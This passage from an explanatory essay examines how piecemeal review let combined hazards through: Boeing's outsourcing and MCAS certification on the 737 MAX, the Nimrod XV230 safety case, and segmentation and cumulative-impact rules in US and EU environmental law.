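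Common ownership should make it easier for Boeing to change how Spirit's former factories work, since it no longer has to renegotiate a contract, and staff there have less reason to hide a defect from Boeing. But the bolts went missing in Boeing's own factory, after Boeing's own procedures failed. If Boeing had already owned Spirit, the damaged rivets might never have reached that factory. Once they had, somebody would still have had to open the plug, record that it had been opened and close it properly.

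Hart-Smith gives an example from Wichita, where Spirit later had its headquarters. Boeing owned both the Wichita and Seattle factories throughout this period. For older 737s, Wichita sent the fuselage to Seattle as three separate barrels, which always failed to line up. For the next generation of 737s, Boeing had Wichita complete the whole fuselage. The new design filled the gaps between barrels with upper and lower panels that workers could adjust to fit, instead of joining the barrels directly. The sections fit together better once the people who made them were also responsible for joining them.

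British Aerospace's Bristol factory once assembled the outer part of a wing before sending it to the company's factory at Chester. The wing was a tapered box, and the outer part would not slide into the inner one. These examples suggest that common ownership lets a company put one person in charge of both sides of a joint, but doesn't ensure that it will.

### Dividing the work well

Few people think Boeing should make everything itself. GS Yuasa knew much more about making cells than an aircraft company would, and Boeing might have built a worse battery. In the Los Angeles Times' *787 Dreamliner teaches Boeing costly lesson on outsourcing*, Hiltzik grants that outsourcing is a good way to use specialist skills that would be expensive to duplicate. Even Hart-Smith preferred buying a precise part to making an imprecise one in-house, and he supported outsourcing engines and avionics, which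 only a few specialists make and which account for about half the cost of a large aircraft.

Other aircraft companies have divided their work successfully, so division alone does not explain what went wrong with the 787. Embraer pioneered outsourcing in the industry and Bombardier followed. Kuhlmann, Reinhold and colleagues compared these two with Airbus and Boeing and found results ranging from great success to severe delays and losses of quality.

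Airbus is Hart-Smith's fullest example. It made all its wings in Britain and all its horizontal tails in Spain, so each factory could afford expensive machines and make its parts precisely. It also left some dimensions undefined where the wing meets the fuselage, so workers could adjust the fit at final assembly. Hart-Smith was less impressed by its fuselages, which had more joints than they needed because several countries wanted a share of the work.

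He concluded that Airbus's approach could be economical if the company planned the work at every site together with the final assembly. The integrator therefore has to keep control of the order of assembly and the joints between suppliers' parts. He also wanted the integrator to keep making enough of the aircraft for its engineers to learn how to write specifications. The battery case suggests that the integrator should keep a list of the assumptions behind each part and test the most important assumptions under the conditions in the finished aircraft. The NTSB accepted that outsourcing can be "practical and effective" when somebody has verified every aspect of a component's design, manufacture and certification.

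All this costs money, and an engineer who designs few parts but understands many can seem to repeat the work of the suppliers' engineers, especially to managers who judge each department by its own costs. Hart-Smith had warned against judging departments this way, because extra spending on planning in one department may save far more on assembly in another.

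## Changes approved one at a time on the Boeing 737 MAX and the RAF Nimrod

Aircraft makers often modify an older design instead of starting a new one, and reviewers then look mainly at what has changed. This saves work, since nobody has to prove again that an old wing is strong enough. But each change can pass review while the aircraft as a whole becomes dangerous. This happened to Boeing's 737 MAX over a few years and to the RAF's Nimrod patrol aircraft over a few decades.

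The 737 MAX was the 12th derivative of an airliner that the FAA first certified in 1967. Two MAX aircraft crashed soon after take-off, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. On both flights a sensor failed, and its false readings caused an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down repeatedly.

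### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than the previous generation, the 737 NG. Because the 737 sits close to the ground, Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher up. This made the nose more likely to rise at a high *angle of attack*, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing loses lift and the aircraft stalls. In a tight high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots also felt the control column slacken when its resistance should have changed smoothly. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but these didn't solve the problem, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing added MCAS instead.

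MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally raise and lower the nose by pulling or pushing the column, which moves the elevator, a hinged panel on the stabilizer's rear edge. If the stabilizer tilts far enough, it can overpower the elevator. The version Boeing delivered worked as follows, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019):

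1. MCAS became active when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted and the measured angle of attack passed a threshold that depended on speed.
2. It tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down.
3. Once the measured angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabilizer back.
4. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the measured angle was still too high five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

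The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. If that sensor gave a falsely high reading, the measured angle might never fall below the threshold, and MCAS would keep pushing the nose down.

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The stabilizer moved nose-down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the pilots countered each movement until the last few, which they countered only partly. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had met the same fault, switched off the stabilizer's electric motor, adjusted the stabilizer by hand and landed safely. The Ethiopian pilots apparently switched off the motor too, but by then the stabilizer was pushing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. Flight data suggest that the motor was on again shortly before the crash, when MCAS pushed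 the nose down once more.

### How MCAS grew

Boeing first designed MCAS for high-speed turns. During flight tests it found that the MAX also behaved unacceptably near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to cover those conditions. The air pushes less hard on the tail at low speed, so the stabilizer has to move farther to have the same effect.

After the crashes, the FAA set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how MCAS grew over three revisions of its software requirements. Revision C covered only high speeds, Revision D added low speeds, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical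 case, presumably because the stabilizer is most powerful there, and that adding low speeds therefore required no new analysis.

The NTSB's account differs slightly. It reports that after the March 2016 change, pilots reevaluated the hazards in a simulator and Boeing kept the same severity rating. Both accounts could be true if the pilots rechecked how severe a failure would be but nobody revised the written analysis of how it might happen.

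The severity rating depended on how fast pilots would react. Boeing assumed they would take one second to notice a fault and three more to respond. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, so the stabilizer would move 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. The first automatic movements on the two accident flights lasted ten and nine seconds. At the same rate, the stabilizer would have moved about 2.7 and 2.4 degrees, more than twice as far as Boeing had assumed.

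The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault to expect and how to respond. JATR found no studies supporting the figure, but found several in which pilots took much longer, including one of working airline pilots.

### Hazards that the analyses missed

Repeating the simulator tests would probably not have revealed the danger. In those tests, Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would, but did not simulate the failed sensor. A failed sensor can also trigger the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Boeing's test pilots therefore did not have to handle several problems at once, as the airline pilots did. Boeing rated unintended MCAS operation in normal flight as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

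Boeing rated an MCAS failure "hazardous" in some less usual flight conditions. A failure with this rating must have a chance of no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing met this limit partly by counting a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in those conditions, so the system itself only needed a failure chance of 1 in 10,000. JATR objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests. Multiplying the two figures also assumes that the failure and the flight conditions are independent, which would be wrong if the failure tended to push the aircraft into those conditions.

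Boeing also had a study of how failures combine across the whole aircraft. For the angle-of-attack sensors, the study covered only the worst case, in which one sensor was dead and the other gave false readings. Boeing already regarded that case as catastrophic, so it did not update the study when it added MCAS.

This reasoning overlooks probability. Suppose, using invented figures, that each sensor fails once in 100,000 flight hours, independently of the other. The chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, and a regulator could reasonably accept a catastrophe that rare. If a new function makes a single failed sensor just as dangerous, the catastrophe becomes about 200,000 times as likely, because either sensor could cause it, or 100,000 times as likely if the function uses only one sensor at a time, as MCAS did. An analyst who looked only at the worst case would see no change.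 Not every sensor failure would cause a crash, but the example shows why the study needed updating.

The FAA's Changed Product Rule for modified aircraft also requires a manufacturer to assess only the parts it changes and any areas affected by the change. Boeing kept the NG's angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS had no effect on them, so they fell outside the review even though they could affect MCAS. JATR's members recommended that reviewers also consider "areas affecting a change".

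JATR accepted that Boeing and the FAA had followed this rule, but concluded that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in the documents submitted to the FAA. The panel would have accepted several well-organised documents instead of a separate safety assessment for MCAS, as long as together they analysed what the function did, including its connections to unchanged equipment.

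Boeing had instead revised many of its 737 NG documents. The description of MCAS was scattered across them, and Boeing kept parts of the old safety analysis without adequately checking whether they still applied. Its engineers also did not consider MCAS new, partly because a military tanker already used a function with the same name, although the tanker's version covered only high speeds.

### Which reviewers received which documents

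The FAA's office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers. The Boeing unit that did certification work on the FAA's behalf had about 1,500 people. By November 2016, four months before certification, the FAA had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing.

The documents on MCAS were mainly in two of these plans, one for the stabilizer and one for the automatic flight system. The FAA initially kept the right to approve the safety analysis in each. In December 2016 it delegated approval of the stabilizer analysis to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the automatic flight system analysis because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing.

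The findings of JATR and the House committee give this picture of what people knew about MCAS:

| Reviewers | What they received | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| FAA engineers | Safety analyses and a summary of the hazard assessment, too late to influence the design | The detailed assumptions, the study of combined failures and a clear account of MCAS's inputs and limits |
| FAA board that set pilot training | A draft pilots' manual with MCAS removed | Enough information about MCAS to judge what training pilots needed |
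| Boeing's chief project engineer on the MAX | The redesign, which he approved | Knowledge that MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly |
| Airline pilots | A manual and training that left out MCAS | An explanation of what MCAS did |

The chief project engineer's case is perhaps the most surprising, since he was senior enough to see the whole aircraft. Boeing also relied heavily on its test pilots to judge whether the parts worked together. They were competent to do this, but the scattered documents limited how well they could judge.

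The FAA wrote 88 "issue papers" on the MAX, documents in which it settles unusual questions with a manufacturer, but none was specifically about MCAS. JATR believes that the FAA would probably have required one if its technical staff had fully understood MCAS, and that the paper would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the elevator. This is plausible, but a reviewer with a complete description might still have accepted the assumed four-second pilot reaction time, because FAA guidance supported it. A review of the whole function would have been more likely to expose its dependence on one sensor than to correct the shared assumption about how quickly pilots would react.

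### What Boeing did not tell the FAA

The FAA missed some information because it was scattered across documents, but Boeing also withheld information. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator, and found the result "catastrophic". This result bore directly on the four-second assumption. Boeing cited it repeatedly in an internal document from 2015 to 2018, but never gave it to the FAA, because no rule specifically required Boeing to do so.

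Boeing also had reasons to play down MCAS. It wanted 737 NG pilots to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training. In 2013 a group of employees worried that emphasising MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name internally but describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to the existing speed trim system, which also moved the stabilizer. A Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed to the plan.

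Boeing told the House committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS by name and described it as new. The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, accept that Boeing did not hide the function's existence, but complain that Boeing's description of it discouraged closer scrutiny. The Department of Transportation's inspector general similarly found that the FAA had not focused its work on MCAS, because Boeing had presented it as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions.

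At 8:00 on the morning of 30 March 2016, two senior managers approved the extension of MCAS to lower speeds. At 11:16, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign. The committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about it, so it is unclear whether he concealed it from the FAA or the division of labour inside Boeing had kept it from him too. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

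Some people at Boeing asked the right questions. In December 2015, an employee authorised to act for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, an adviser to the authorised employees asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately. The same month, an engineer asked whether repeated activations were a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, except that the pilot "could fight the MCAS input" and gradually end up with the stabilizer far out of position, which is close to what happened on the Lion Air flight.

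None of these concerns reached the FAA, whereas Walter Somers had taken its suspicions about the supergun to the government. The authorised employees were supposed to represent the government but worked for Boeing, the company they were checking. Boeing's procedures called for them to try to settle a problem within the company first, and to submit a summary of any conversation they had with the FAA. JATR also found signs that managers put undue pressure on them.

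A stricter duty to disclose would have given the FAA the simulator result and perhaps the engineers' questions. But the FAA had only two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme, and those staff would still have had to connect the result to the single sensor and the low-speed redesign. More documents might have made that connection harder to see, since JATR thought the amount of detail already made it hard to get an overall view.

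### Three changes to the Nimrod

The Nimrod's dangerous combination took much longer to develop. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire on a mission over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died.

The Nimrod was based on the Comet, an early jet airliner. Crews could shut down some of its engines on long patrols to save fuel, and a pipe called the *cross-feed duct* carried hot air from a running engine to restart the others. The later MR2 version carried more electronics and needed more cooling, so its designers added a *supplementary conditioning pack*, a cooling unit that also took hot air from the engines through this ductwork. Ducts that crews had used mainly to start engines could then stay hot for much of a flight. Later, engineers added equipment for air-to-air refuelling, which gave fuel another way to escape.

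Each of the three features had a sensible purpose, but together they put hot pipes near places where fuel could collect. XV230 had just refuelled in the air when the fire started. Investigators concluded that fuel had either overflowed during refuelling or leaked from the fuel system, then reached an exposed part of the hot duct.

A fire needs fuel and heat at the same time, so the risks from these changes multiply. Suppose, using invented figures, that the duct was originally hot for 1% of a flight, that the cooling unit raised this to 50%, and that refuelling made escaped fuel ten times as likely. If escaped fuel and a hot duct are independent, fuel becomes 500 times as likely to meet a hot duct (50 × 10). An engineer who assessed the refuelling equipment against the original aircraft would find only a tenfold increase in a very small risk. The real changes could have interacted in the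 same way.

A long safety record was poor evidence against this danger, because years of flying before the RAF introduced air-to-air refuelling could not show how often refuelling would bring fuel into contact with a hot duct. Boeing made a similar mistake with the 787's battery when it relied on cells that had worked well in industry.

### A safety case that did not cover the whole aircraft

Unlike MCAS, the Nimrod had a document that was meant to cover everything. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It lists the hazards, estimates how likely and how serious each one is, and shows what has been done to control it. A proper safety case has to cover the aircraft in its current state, including every modification.

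British regulations made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002, according to the *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. BAE Systems, which had inherited responsibility for the design, did the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case between 2001 and 2005. The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the Nimrod did the third, and the defence technology company QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

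Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, reviewed the accident at the Defence Secretary's request. He thought the safety case was the best opportunity to find design flaws that had been in the Nimrod for years. But the safety case contained many errors and missed the main dangers. He called it "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*, and held BAE Systems substantially responsible.

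BAE Systems left many hazards "open" (unresolved) or "unclassified" (not rated for seriousness). An unfinished list can still be useful if its readers know it is unfinished, but according to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, Haddon-Cave found that the leader of BAE's work on the safety case had not been open about large gaps in the analysis. He also found that another manager had been prepared to let the customer receive a "deliberately misleading impression" of how complete it was.

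He blamed the problem partly on a belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because of its service history. Someone who already believes this has little reason to examine an old duct closely, and may treat the safety case as paperwork. The ministry and QinetiQ were supposed to provide further checks, but like the reviewers at NASA, they relied on earlier work. BAE Systems had not finished that work, and neither the ministry nor QinetiQ stopped the flawed document.

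In November 2004, while the safety case was still in preparation, a hot-air duct for the supplementary conditioning pack burst on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call". The burst gave people a physical reason to examine the duct and what was near it, even if they had overlooked the danger on paper.

The Nimrod's safety case may have been worse in one respect than having none. Reviewers who believe the whole aircraft has been assessed have less reason to ask for an assessment than those who know it has not. The same problem could arise if a restricted AI's plan came with a safety analysis that reviewers trusted because it was long. They would need to know which hazards remained open, who had checked each conclusion, and whether the analysis described the latest version of the plan.

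### When a change should reopen the assessment

Reassessing a whole aircraft after every modification would be impractical, because a new part can combine with the existing ones in so many ways. Checking the new part against each existing part in turn may be manageable, but it can miss a danger like that of MCAS, which came from the combination of the function, the sensor and the pilot.

The JATR recommended assuming that a change affects the whole aircraft until somebody shows otherwise. The depth of the assessment would then depend on how much the change could affect the aircraft. This shift in the burden of proof is an improvement, but someone still has to decide where the effects stop. Boeing made that kind of decision when it judged that extending MCAS to low speeds did not require a new analysis.

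Fixed triggers could reduce reliance on that judgement. For example, a regulator could require a new analysis whenever a function gains authority over a control surface, operates in new conditions or depends on a sensor in a new way. MCAS would have set off the first two triggers when Boeing expanded it, and the third when Boeing introduced it. Fixed triggers would also catch some harmless changes and could miss unanticipated kinds of change, so they would supplement expert judgement rather than replace it.

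JATR also wanted a safety group independent of the designers, with authority to influence the design. A team may assess its own system competently without learning that another team's change has undermined one of its assumptions. An independent group could look for such conflicts, but it would need access to every team's current work and enough time to read it.

When Boeing redesigned MCAS after the crashes, the FAA appointed an independent team of specialists in aircraft safety, systems and flight testing to review the work, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). Boeing changed MCAS to use both angle-of-attack sensors. That change alone would not necessarily have stopped the repeated activations, which the FAA's *737 RTS Summary* (2022) treats as a separate safety issue from the original reliance on one sensor.

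Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of certain functions that act without a pilot's command. The Act also limits what the FAA may delegate before it has checked a manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. It addresses fragmentation by directing the agency to work towards judging changes as part of the whole aircraft.

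In Britain, Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. He later praised the ministry for responding quickly and thoroughly. In 2010 the ministry created the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the people who buy and operate its aircraft. The people checking airworthiness were then no longer also responsible for delivering an aircraft on time or keeping it flying.

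It is difficult to tell how much safer these reforms have made aircraft. The RAF retired the Nimrod MR2 in 2010, so it has no later safety record to examine. The 2024 door plug accident isn't a good test of the American law either, because it was mainly a failure of manufacturing rather than certification.

Fatal crashes are also too rare to give a quick answer. At the time of the MAX investigation, airliners worldwide had about one fatal crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, according to JATR. A new aircraft type would have to make about 9 million flights without one before anyone could be 95% confident that its rate was below one in 3 million. Regulators could learn sooner by checking whether manufacturers now update their analyses when a design changes, and how often this leads them to alter the design before anyone flies in it.

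## Environmental law on cumulative effects

Since the 1970s, environmental law has tried to make somebody judge the joint effect of projects that officials approve separately. It is the longest-running attempt of its kind. The task is in some ways harder than reviewing an aircraft, because the projects in a river valley often have different owners and need permits from different agencies, and no integrator is responsible for the valley as a whole.

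### From railway passengers to marshes

The economist Kahn gave the problem its usual name in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). He used the example of Ithaca, New York, which lost its passenger trains although most residents would have preferred to keep them. They had travelled by car, plane and bus often enough that the service ended. Each time, they were choosing only how to travel that day, and nobody asked them whether Ithaca should have a railway. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) reproduces Kahn's general point that if 100 customers each choose x, the market delivers X, which equals 100x, but the same customers might have rejected X in a vote.

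Better information would not have helped the residents much. One who foresaw the closure could not have prevented it by taking the train herself.

Odum (1982), in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, applied Kahn's idea to nature. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their coastal marshland through hundreds of decisions about small tracts. Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to keep the marshes if anyone had asked. In Florida, people added drainage canals, roads, retirement villages and wells one at a time, and together these reduced the flow of water into the Everglades and worsened droughts and fires there.

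Odum wanted higher levels of government to decide such questions on a large scale, but he was pessimistic that they would. He observed that politicians find it much easier to rule on a single tract of land than to plan a region, and that higher levels of government get caught in red tape and leave the decisions to lower levels by default.

### The American rules

By the time Odum wrote, the United States had a law partly aimed at this problem. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which dates from 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before building, funding or approving them. An agency often begins with a short *environmental assessment*. If this finds significant effects, the agency must write a full *environmental impact statement*. NEPA is purely procedural, so it allows an agency to approve a harmful project if the agency has properly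 reported the harm.

In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), which advises the President, issued regulations on how federal agencies should assess the environmental effects of their projects. The council defined a project's *cumulative impact* as its effect when added to other past, present and reasonably foreseeable future actions, whoever carries them out. Such an impact, it wrote, could result from "individually minor but collectively significant actions". An agency therefore had to consider other actions besides its own project, including those taken outside the federal government.

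The Supreme Court had already moved towards this in *Kleppe v. Sierra Club* (1976). It held that when an agency has several proposals pending at once that would have a "cumulative or synergistic" effect on a region, it must consider them together. The phrase covers effects that interact as well as those that add up. But the Sierra Club lost, because it wanted a study of coal development across the northern Great Plains and the Court found that nobody had proposed a plan for the whole region. The scattered development that worried Kahn and Odum usually has no such plan either.

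Another rule forbids *segmentation*, in which an agency splits one project into several reviews. Without this rule, an agency could divide a project with a substantial impact into parts that each had an insignificant impact. The 1978 regulations required agencies to review "connected actions" together, including interdependent parts of a larger action that depend on it for their justification.

### Four upgrades to one pipeline

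*Delaware Riverkeeper Network, et al v. FERC* (2014), from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, is a clear example of segmentation. FERC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, approves interstate gas pipelines.

The Tennessee Gas Pipeline Company owned a line that carried gas from Pennsylvania to New Jersey. Its eastern half consisted almost entirely of 24-inch pipe. Starting in 2010, the company laid 30-inch pipe alongside and connected the two. It did this in four projects and applied to FERC for each of them separately:

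| Project | New pipe | Status while FERC reviewed the Northeast Upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 300 Line | About 130 miles in eight sections | Under construction |
| Northeast Supply Diversification | 6.8 miles in one section | Under review for the first six months |
| Northeast Upgrade | 40 miles in five sections | Under review |
| MPP | 7.9 miles in one section | Under review for the last six months |

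The last three projects filled the seven gaps that the first had left. In its assessment of the Northeast Upgrade, FERC did not consider the other three projects and recommended a finding of no significant impact. The environmental groups that sued said that the Northeast Upgrade alone had cleared 265 acres of forest and that the four projects together had permanently deforested 628 acres.

FERC had received all four applications, so it was in an excellent position to see the whole plan. Outsiders saw it too. In November 2010, before the company had formally applied to build the Northeast Upgrade, the groups told FERC that the project was part of a larger development. Pennsylvania's Bureau of Forestry had already urged FERC to evaluate the whole corridor. Neighbours and a county conservation district later raised the same concern.

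FERC defended its separate reviews using criteria from an earlier subway case. An agency may review one segment alone if the segment has *logical termini*, meaning sensible end points, and *substantial independent utility*, meaning it would be worth building without the others. Reviewing it alone must also leave alternatives open and not commit federal money to the related projects. The court rejected FERC's defence on the first two criteria alone.

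FERC argued that no end point for the project was more logical than another. The judges replied that, by that reasoning, FERC could approve a pipeline one foot at a time. They accepted that end points are hard to choose on a city's highways, where traffic joins and leaves everywhere. But gas entered this part of the line at one end and flowed through all the new sections to the other.

FERC argued that each project had independent utility because the company had signed separate contracts with customers for the capacity it added. The court was unconvinced, because a company could sign such contracts even for segments a hundred yards long. The company's pricing also undermined the argument. The company had told FERC that the Northeast Upgrade was cheap only because the earlier 300 Line Project had included the expensive work.

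The capacity figures show how much the projects depended on one another. The first project added about 350 million cubic feet of gas a day with 130 miles of pipe. The Northeast Upgrade added about 636 million with only 40 miles, roughly six times as much per mile, although it also included more compression. When FERC set prices, it counted the benefits of combining the projects, but it did not assess their environmental effects together.

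The judges put a lot of weight on timing. If the company had finished the first project ten years before proposing the next, they would have been more inclined to treat the two as independent. Timing is reasonable evidence of whether the projects were one plan, but a forest that loses a strip of trees every ten years can end up in the same condition as one that loses all the strips within three years.

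Tennessee Gas said that when it began the first project, it did not know it was starting a complete overhaul. The court said this might be true but did not matter, because by the time FERC reviewed the Northeast Upgrade, the connections between the projects were obvious and people had pointed them out. Applied this way, the rule does not require proof that a company split its plan on purpose, so it can cover unintentional fragmentation as well as concealment.

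The groups also won on cumulative impact. FERC had dismissed the other projects' effects as temporary and separated from this project's by time and distance, and had said in one sentence that it did not expect them to contribute significantly. According to the groups' comments, FERC's assessment identified ten existing or proposed pipelines within 50 miles but did not analyze their combined effects in detail.

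The ruling came too late to save the trees. The company had built the four projects by 2013, and the court did not send the matter back to FERC for further study until June 2014. Judge Janice Rogers Brown observed that with several of the projects complete, the practical result could only be a more thorough analysis.

### The law since 2025

The 1978 regulations are no longer in force. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) dropped the definition of cumulative impact in 2020 and restored it in 2022, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker*. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 1977 order that required CEQ to issue regulations and agencies to follow them. CEQ concluded that without this order it had no authority to bind other agencies, and removed all its NEPA regulations, effective April 2025. Its *Removal of National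 Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made this final in January 2026.

The statute still applies, and each agency now follows its own procedures. Some commenters objected that the removal would create uncertainty and eliminate important safeguards. The Council on Environmental Quality replied that it would keep the agencies consistent through consultation, guidance and a template for their procedures. Agencies can adapt the template, however, so two agencies reviewing parts of the same development may define its effects differently. Commenters who supported the removal saw this flexibility as an advantage because an agency could fit its reviews to its own programmes.

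The other large change came from the Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). Seven counties in Utah wanted to build an 88-mile railway to connect the oil-rich Uinta Basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages, including appendices. The Board forecast how many wells producers might add and estimated that the extra oil could cause emissions equal to 0.04% to 0.1% of the global total. The upper figure is about what Ireland emits. But the Board did not fully analyse the drilling or the Gulf Coast refining, because it had no authority over either.

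The D.C. Circuit ruled that these effects were reasonably foreseeable and that the Board should have studied them further. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in May 2025. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five of the eight justices who took part, held that an agency need not evaluate the effects of a separate project, even one that would foreseeably follow from the project it is approving. He thought this was especially clear when the agency does not regulate the separate project. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) describes the decision as narrowing the scope of review that NEPA requires.

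Agencies must still study a project's own effects that occur later or far away, such as fish deaths many miles downstream from polluted run-off. Kavanaugh also recognised a grey area for projects that are close in time and place, such as a ski resort and houses built next door at the same time. The agency must then decide whether they are really a single project within its authority, and courts must accept its answer if it is reasonable. Even if an agency wrongly leaves some effects out of its study, a court need not cancel the approval unless there is reason to believe that a fuller study might have changed the agency's decision.

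The four pipeline upgrades might still count as one project, since they were physically joined, close in time and all under FERC's authority. But the regulations that the D.C. Circuit relied on are no longer in force, and judges would have to give FERC more latitude. An agency may still choose to study the effects of other projects alongside its own, though a court is now much less likely to require it to.

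### How far a review should reach

Kavanaugh's practical argument was about delay. The Board approved the railway in December 2021, and construction had still not begun when the Court ruled. He wrote that opponents of a project, not all of them motivated by environmental concerns, use NEPA to block or slow it, and that agencies afraid of lawsuits respond with longer and longer studies. As a result, he argued, developers build fewer railways, houses and power lines, at greater cost, and wind and solar farms are also affected. Congress had similar concerns in 2023, when it limited most impact statements to 150 pages and two years.

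His other argument was that chains of consequences have no natural end. An airport may lead to a new road, and a pipeline to a new power plant. If an agency had to study everything that would not have happened without its project, the review of a short railway could grow into a review of the American oil industry, written by railway specialists who would have to speculate about refineries.

Opponents of the narrower rule stress that some consequences are easy to predict. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that took part in the case, argued that the government should consider predictable harms before it acts. The railway's backers recognised that its main purpose would be to carry oil. More drilling was therefore predictable, although the location and number of the wells were uncertain.

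Kavanaugh is right that the review has to stop somewhere, but the limit of an agency's legal authority is a poor stopping point if the aim is to judge combined effects. He noted that other agencies would review the drilling, but they would probably do so as companies applied for permits. An official judging one well would have the same difficulty as the officer who compares one plant's pollution with what the river can tolerate. The decision on the railway may have been the only one for which someone had forecast all the new wells together.

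Justice Sonia Sotomayor, with two colleagues, reached the same result for a narrower reason. She thought an agency need not study harms it had no legal power to prevent, and that the Board could not reject a railway because of what others would do with its cargo. One Board member, Oberman, had voted against approval, believing the Board could weigh the harm from oil development and refuse.

Sotomayor's reason is the better one, because a study does little good if the agency that commissioned it has to ignore the result. But NEPA is meant to inform the public as well as officials, and a forecast that the Board could not act on might still have been useful to a state deciding how many wells to allow.

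The argument about delay is stronger against repeating a broad study for every project than against doing one study for a whole region, because officials could check each application against the regional study fairly quickly. American law has never generally required regional studies, and after *Kleppe* a court could not easily order one where no agency had proposed a regional plan.

### The European rules

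European Union law also forbids splitting projects to avoid review, a practice that European lawyers call "salami slicing". The Court of Justice gave the leading judgment, *Commission v Ireland* (C-392/96), in 1999. A 1985 directive required assessments for projects likely to have significant effects on the environment, but for many types of project it let governments set thresholds below which no assessment was needed. Ireland set its thresholds for peat extraction, forestry and land reclamation by size alone.

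The Court ruled that Ireland had exceeded its discretion. A small project can do serious harm in a sensitive place, and if a government ignores cumulative effects, every project of a certain type may escape assessment even though together they do significant damage. No peat extraction project in Ireland had been assessed, although mechanised digging was steadily destroying valuable bogs. The Court faulted Ireland for leaving developers able to defeat the directive's purpose by splitting projects, without requiring proof that any developer had split one deliberately.

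The Habitats Directive of 1992 goes further for protected nature sites. Authorities must assess any plan or project likely to affect such a site significantly, "either individually or in combination with other plans or projects". They may approve it only if they have established that it will not harm the integrity of the site. Projects of overriding public interest with no alternative are exempt from this condition, but the government must then compensate for the damage.

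This test therefore gives officials a power that NEPA does not give American officials. Once existing factories discharge nearly all the pollution that a protected river can take, the authority must normally refuse the next factory, however little it would add. This protects the river but can seem unfair to the new factory, which may be cleaner than the others. Setting a cap for each factory in advance, as in the earlier example of ten plants on a river, would avoid this unfairness.

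### Five steps and where they fail

The D.C. Circuit applied its test for a meaningful cumulative analysis to the pipeline. Under this test, an agency must identify the area its project will affect, the project's effects there, the other projects affecting the same area, the effects of those projects, and the overall effect if all these effects accumulate. In practice, assessors also need to choose a baseline and decide how much harm is too much, and somebody has to be responsible for the result.

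The baseline is the condition against which assessors measure change. If they use the present condition, they leave out everything that earlier projects destroyed. Suppose that each new project fills in 2% of the remaining marsh. Every assessment would truthfully report a loss of 2%, but after 35 projects less than half the marsh would be left. Using the original condition as the baseline would reveal the total loss, although records of that condition may not exist.

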